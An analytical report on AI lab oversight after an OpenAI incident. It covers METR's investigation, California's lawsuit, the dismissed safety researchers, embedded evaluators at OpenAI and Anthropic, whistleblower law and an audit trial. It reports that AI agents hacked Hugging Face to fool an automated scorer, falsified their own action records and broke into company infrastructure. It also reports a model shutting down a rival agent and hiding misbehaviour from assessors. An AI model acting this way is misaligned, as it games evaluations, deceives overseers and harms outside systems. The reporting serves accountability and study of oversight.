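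The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. To get the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept the change, OpenAI agreed to keep the committee within the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the Preparedness Framework would allow the release. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, describes the California agreement as binding. OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes, but it has to answer to the attorneys general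 if it drops these commitments.

Most of these oversight procedures concern releases, and OpenAI was never going to release the model behind the attack. The committee's power to require safety measures may be broad enough to cover an internal test. But the directors could have used it only if they knew about the test, and OpenAI says that even the leaders who ran the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. In July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the company's review (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) later asked Altman when the committee had first heard of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

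Once management understood what had happened, OpenAI quickly locked away the model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that it also held back its largest planned training run. No regulator had ordered these steps. As the operator, OpenAI could have stopped the work at any time, but the people who saw the warnings in June did not recognise how serious they were.

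### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI investigated the attack itself and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states the terms of this access unusually openly.

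Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the bad behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including:

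- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had spread
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

All seven questions concern the agents and the test they were taking. None covers whether OpenAI's staff took due care, for instance whether a competent team would have stopped the run on 27 June. An audit checks conduct against a stated standard. The agreement set no standard for the investigators to apply, so the inquiry was not an audit, though people on both sides have called it one. The investigators could establish much of what the agents had done, but they had no mandate to decide whether the research had been irresponsible.

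Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' private reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them nearly 1,200, some of which they already had. To test the larger set, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could check OpenAI's evidence in this way only because OpenAI was willing to have them back.

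The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. They had no direct access to the company's systems and had to ask it for data. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

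METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to run Sol. The credits had little use outside the investigation, so they look more like laboratory access than payment. METR still depended on OpenAI for the computing it needed to do the review.

OpenAI also had the right to redact the report before publication. METR and Redwood could always describe the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. Unusually for an edited report, METR marked many of the cuts and stated at the front that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

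OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response. In a footnote, METR admitted it had been "consciously aware" that its work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Few reviewers would admit to such an influence, so the footnote is a good reason to trust METR's honesty. But METR did not identify the passages it softened, so readers cannot correct for the softening.

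### What the review found, and what its critics wanted

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR refined this explanation, finding that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but wrongly expected an automated scorer to disqualify answers they had obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Some had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and over 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. This matters for later inquiries because investigators will rely on such records.

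Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. METR did not publish them either, but it reported that they clearly restricted the agents to one intended way of solving each task. The public therefore learned of this restriction from outsiders rather than from OpenAI.

In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Blumenthal accused OpenAI of restricting independent auditing. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. The period was formally 18 days, but the investigators saw hardly anything from before 7 July, so his complaint is right in substance. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood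 anything they requested, and whether it had given them data about that site. Blumenthal wants Congress to require such audits by law.

OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's data supported the claim about 13 July, but METR was not allowed to test the claim about 26 June. The dates are sensible for a history of one attack, but they left out the unauthorised message boards of May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. Both are relevant to judging whether OpenAI can contain its models.

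Other critics objected that three people were too few and that no other industry would call the arrangement independent. The company could edit the report, and could choose not to invite the reviewers back if it disliked the result. Some wanted a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes without an airline's permission.

METR replied to part of this in advance, noting that OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still running, answered their questions openly and shared more data than it first offered. METR thought this set an excellent precedent. It published its findings on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, which is impressively fast. But the precedent is less attractive if other companies copy the exclusions along with the access, because an operator could then satisfy public demand for an independent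 report without letting anyone examine its own conduct.

OpenAI has already used the report in its defence. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over Hugging Face and other incidents. OpenAI responded that it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report" (CNBC, quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That report does not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is the main issue in the lawsuit, because OpenAI's terms for the inquiry excluded the question.

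### What the states have tried to find out

State officials had been asking for information since the summer. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were jointly demanding answers. Bonta opened an investigation about a year after signing the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure.

According to the lawsuit, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. If the state's version is right, METR learned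 more about the Hugging Face attack by invitation than California did by subpoena. OpenAI had a reason to treat them differently, since anything it gave the state could become evidence against it.

California argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that this testing created a public nuisance and, together with misleading statements about safety, broke its law on unfair competition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. California also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which would be significant for a company of OpenAI's size only if the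 court counted a great many violations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it does not answer the charge of carelessness. If all the laboratories run such tests with weak precautions, they may all be negligent. A trial could finally examine OpenAI's conduct with witnesses under oath, and a judge, unlike METR, could order changes. But the trial would come long after the tests.

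### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. Wang was a prominent supporter of slowing AI development. On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety bodies, and OpenAI answered publicly the next day.

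Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no written reason for firing him and told him only that it was for the way he communicated with METR, without details of what he had said or when. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, he objected that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that on his last call with the company, OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

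In the letter, the three said they believed they had acted within their mandate and had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They denied leaking information about OpenAI's new model designs to the press. They also said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email and, according to the Associated Press (2026), that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

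OpenAI first accused the three of breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. In its note of 9 October, it referred to a thorough investigation and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. The company later told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It declined to say more because it generally keeps employment matters private.

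These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI has not publicly denied telling Korbak and Balesni that their contacts with outside organisations were the problem, and its charge of improper access is consistent with Wang's account of what happened with the inbox. The dispute is over how serious the conduct was, what else OpenAI found and whether it would have fired less outspoken employees for the same thing. Settling it would require knowing which information reached METR, what the rules allowed in August, who had approved the contacts and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public. METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

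The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show what happened in October. Mowshowitz also conceded that OpenAI might have sound legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. An employer that had discovered serious misconduct might well issue the same brief statement.

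The letter asked OpenAI for three things:

- to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, without using the dismissals as a pretext for backing away
- to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models
- to support open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones

It also asked the company to write down how employees may work with external safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. The request for written rules is the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether OpenAI has published them to its staff.

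The letter went to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders, who belong to the management that the letter complained about, gave the public answer. The Safety and Security Committee could have asked someone outside management to review the evidence and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. This would have protected the three researchers' privacy while giving their former colleagues some assurance.

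The case matters to outside reviewers even if OpenAI was right. METR's August report depended on researchers who answered questions freely at short notice. An OpenAI employee who saw Korbak lose his job may now consult a lawyer before answering, or not answer at all. An unexplained dismissal adds to this fear because employees cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, and clear rules would reduce it.

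### OpenAI's outside assessors since November

OpenAI went ahead with its plans for outside review. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar promise. Staff of these embedded evaluators work inside the company and see nearly as much as an employee does. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

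Each assessor has its own task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) and one of monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Depending on the task, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

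This goes well beyond the August inquiry. The assessors will study training and safeguards, which OpenAI had kept METR from examining, and they can look for problems before an accident. But the scope of each assessment is still narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In June, an assessor with access to such messages might have learned what the on-call staff knew and why they let the test continue.

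Apollo's terms allow it to talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there is a procedure for getting company statements about things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule may stop trade secrets from leaking, but it also prevents an employee who thinks a manager is hiding something from telling Apollo in confidence. After October, few employees are likely to volunteer for a conversation that the company will hear about.

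In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the four organisations credible and the work valuable, but thought the programme did not meet the promise Altman had made in September. OpenAI did not mention that promise. It tied the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. Anthropic has given METR wider access than this, on terms discussed in the next section.

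### Other dissent from inside the laboratories

AI researchers had asked for protection before the Hugging Face attack. In June 2024, current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

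In July 2026, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, Wang coined this use of "pacing". She put the number of signatories at 1,386, including herself, and guessed they were 8–10% of all staff at the frontier laboratories. Anthropic's corporate account endorsed the petition, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no endorsement from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

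The attack was also one reason Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. His dire warnings about the technology's direction drew lawmakers' attention. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

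The signatories know the unreleased models better than any regulator, and many stand to gain financially if their companies grow, so their alarm deserves weight. A petition is still weaker evidence than an investigation. Even by Wang's estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Some of them may have agreed but feared for their jobs, and others may have thought the danger was exaggerated. Insiders' knowledge is most useful when they can tell an outsider about a specific test, log or decision, but the law only partly protects such disclosures.

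### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Since much dangerous AI research is legal, an employee who reports it may have no protection. Many of these laws also list who may receive a report, typically a government authority or a manager, so an employee who reports to an outside evaluator may not be protected either.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, partly solves the first problem. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include many safety researchers. They may report violations of the act, as well as activities, even legal ones, that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one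 that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns of a plan to test a powerful hacking model in a poorly isolated environment. If she reasonably believes the model could escape and shut down several hospitals, killing more than 50 people, SB 53 protects her when she tells the attorney general, a federal authority or her manager. If she expects at worst $10 million of damage to another software company, the test falls below the act's threshold, and she would need to show that she was reporting a suspected violation of some law. In either case, the act does not protect her for telling METR, because METR is not among the permitted recipients.

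If Korbak lost his job in October for what he told METR, SB 53 would give him little help. If he lost it for warning his superiors that OpenAI could no longer monitor its agents, he might have a claim, provided he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. The act makes such a claim easier to win than an ordinary employment case. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

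The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report inside their organisation or to a public authority. It protects those who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A private conversation with an evaluator does not clearly fall under any of these categories. The report must also concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, and the AI Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A European researcher who reports a reckless but lawful internal experiment may therefore have less protection than a Californian one.

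The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would cover a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and companies could not make workers sign these rights away. Workers could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own superiors. An employee who took the same concern only to an outside evaluator would still need the company's permission.

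## METR inside Anthropic, and the problem of reviewers chosen by the company they review

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working inside the company with access close to that of its own risk assessors. They have much more freedom than METR had during its six days at OpenAI, and Anthropic now permits its employees to warn METR about dangerous tests. But Anthropic chose METR for the job, and METR can continue only with Anthropic's consent.

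### The terms of the October agreement

Anthropic published the terms in a post called *An update on independent evaluators*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the post, reports that the METR team received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

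Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work with its competitors. METR also works with OpenAI. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, as a further precaution against leaks.

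The fear has some basis. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a model's design can matter a great deal for safety. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the model would be harder to monitor, and METR would need Anthropic's approval to examine the cause.

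Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only of information in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Suppose METR writes that a model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 runs, and Anthropic removes the figures. METR could then tell readers that Anthropic had cut a result important to METR's conclusion and that the cut fell outside the agreed categories, but not how often the model had switched off the tool.

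METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
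- The top tier, METR's, adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. A company has good reason to test an outsider's discretion before opening its systems, but an outsider waiting for that access has an incentive to avoid annoying the company.

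Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its own lowest tier does not meet the publication requirement. The terms for METR were also negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow reviewers to interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on their access.

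### What METR has concluded about Anthropic

The reviews that METR published in October and November came from earlier agreements, on less generous terms. They followed two others from the spring.

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect bad intentions. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there was more.

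METR's May review was harsher. It dealt with the dangers of automating AI research, one of the subjects of Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people estimate such things.

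Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. As the Japanese outlet ITmedia reported, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a controlled experiment with several agents sharing a workspace, Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent. It had also hidden some of its bad behaviour from the people assessing it.

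Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or more occasional misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which was METR's chief worry in March. METR may have influenced this, though Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about it.

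Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

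In March and October, METR accepted Anthropic's verdict while criticising the argument for it. This can be reasonable, because if a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low however poor the tests of its intentions are. But readers who accept the verdict are then relying on METR's judgement, not on anything Anthropic has demonstrated. This reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, because the quality of the tests will matter more.

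A larger disagreement came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

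Staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true, one might expect progress to have sped up by much more than a factor of two. The gap between their estimate and the actual speedup supports METR's complaint in May about relying on staff surveys.

METR had also read the private version of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public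 more than "less than two".

The difference bears on whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in November, judging from METR's findings that Anthropic had already passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

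Anthropic set that threshold, updated it in the August report and measured itself against it. METR could dispute the measurement because it had access to the private estimates, but only Anthropic could decide what to do if METR was right. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### Whether a chosen reviewer can be independent

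Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who studies AI governance, has objected that the company picks the reviewer, sets its access and can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. Unlike METR's team, bank examiners work for the state, so a bank cannot replace one whose findings it dislikes.

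METR has been frank about how its dependence on companies affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company had to approve any non-public facts about itself that appeared in the joint public report. No company could veto the public report, but each could withdraw silently until it had approved any disclosures. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations outside human control, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

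METR said it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions partly to preserve good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is easy to defend, but METR chose not to help readers compare the four companies, and people deciding whether to trust a laboratory may well want to know which is the most careless.

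METR protects its independence mainly by taking no fees from the companies it reviews. According to METR, its money comes from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that, it could presumably buy some of the computing power that AI companies now give it free.

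If Anthropic dismissed METR, METR would survive, but it would lose the access it needs to produce this kind of review. The dismissal would hurt Anthropic too, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September as the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and METR could tell the public that it had been thrown out. This may well deter Anthropic from openly dismissing METR. It does less to prevent a company from giving a difficult reviewer slower answers, or from replacing it with an easier one when the agreement ends.

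Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that evaluators can answer doubts about their independence by publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators were competent and tough, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She wanted readers to have to trust METR only not to lie, without also having to trust its scientific judgement. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close, although it omitted the instructions METR gave the AI that helped analyse the evidence.

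Six weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research. Under the agreement for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they cannot tell whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

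McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show competitors how to go faster, and so worsen the danger METR was worried about. He also said the study had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

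McCandlish's argument is serious, and it creates a problem for any reviewer who relies on public evidence. The more a discovery speeds up AI research, the stronger the case for keeping it secret, and the more the public would want to know that someone had checked the company's account of it. The October terms may do little to change this. They limit redactions to narrow categories, but Anthropic lists computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information, and much of the evidence about acceleration probably concerns one or the other. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the withheld evidence under the same duty of secrecy.

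Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Others quoted in the article were more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight that people had been asking for.

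The volume of material supports Krell. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, after models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer study. Six people each reading 100 of these a day would need about 60 working years to finish. Anthropic used Claude to review them. METR would also have to use AI to read on that scale, and would face the risks it ran into at OpenAI.

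A small team can still find a good deal. In March a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and discovered several new weaknesses. The prospect of outside review can also make a company search its own records more carefully. Anthropic had first looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. But six reviewers cannot give much assurance that a laboratory has no problems beyond those they find.

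### The Gujarat audit trial

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly reports from outside auditors. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client, and some auditors charged too little to cover proper measurements.

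The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed with the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could not pick their own.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
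- Engineers from independent technical colleges visited some of the factories soon after the auditors and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were largely false. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust in chimney smoke), auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

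Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditing firms worked in both halves of the trial at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory did not choose and pay them. The old system's failure therefore cannot be explained by dishonest auditors alone. An auditor's good reputation may be a poor guide to how it will report on a client that can replace it.

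Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could fine or close factories and reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

### How far the result applies to AI

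The trial supports Hadfield's objection, since the factories, like Anthropic, chose their reviewers and could drop them. But Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories for their income, while METR takes no fee, publishes much of its reasoning under its own name, and has openly disagreed with Anthropic. The trial is a reason to expect pressure on METR, but it doesn't measure how much METR gives in to it.

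The trial also cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. An AI company that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

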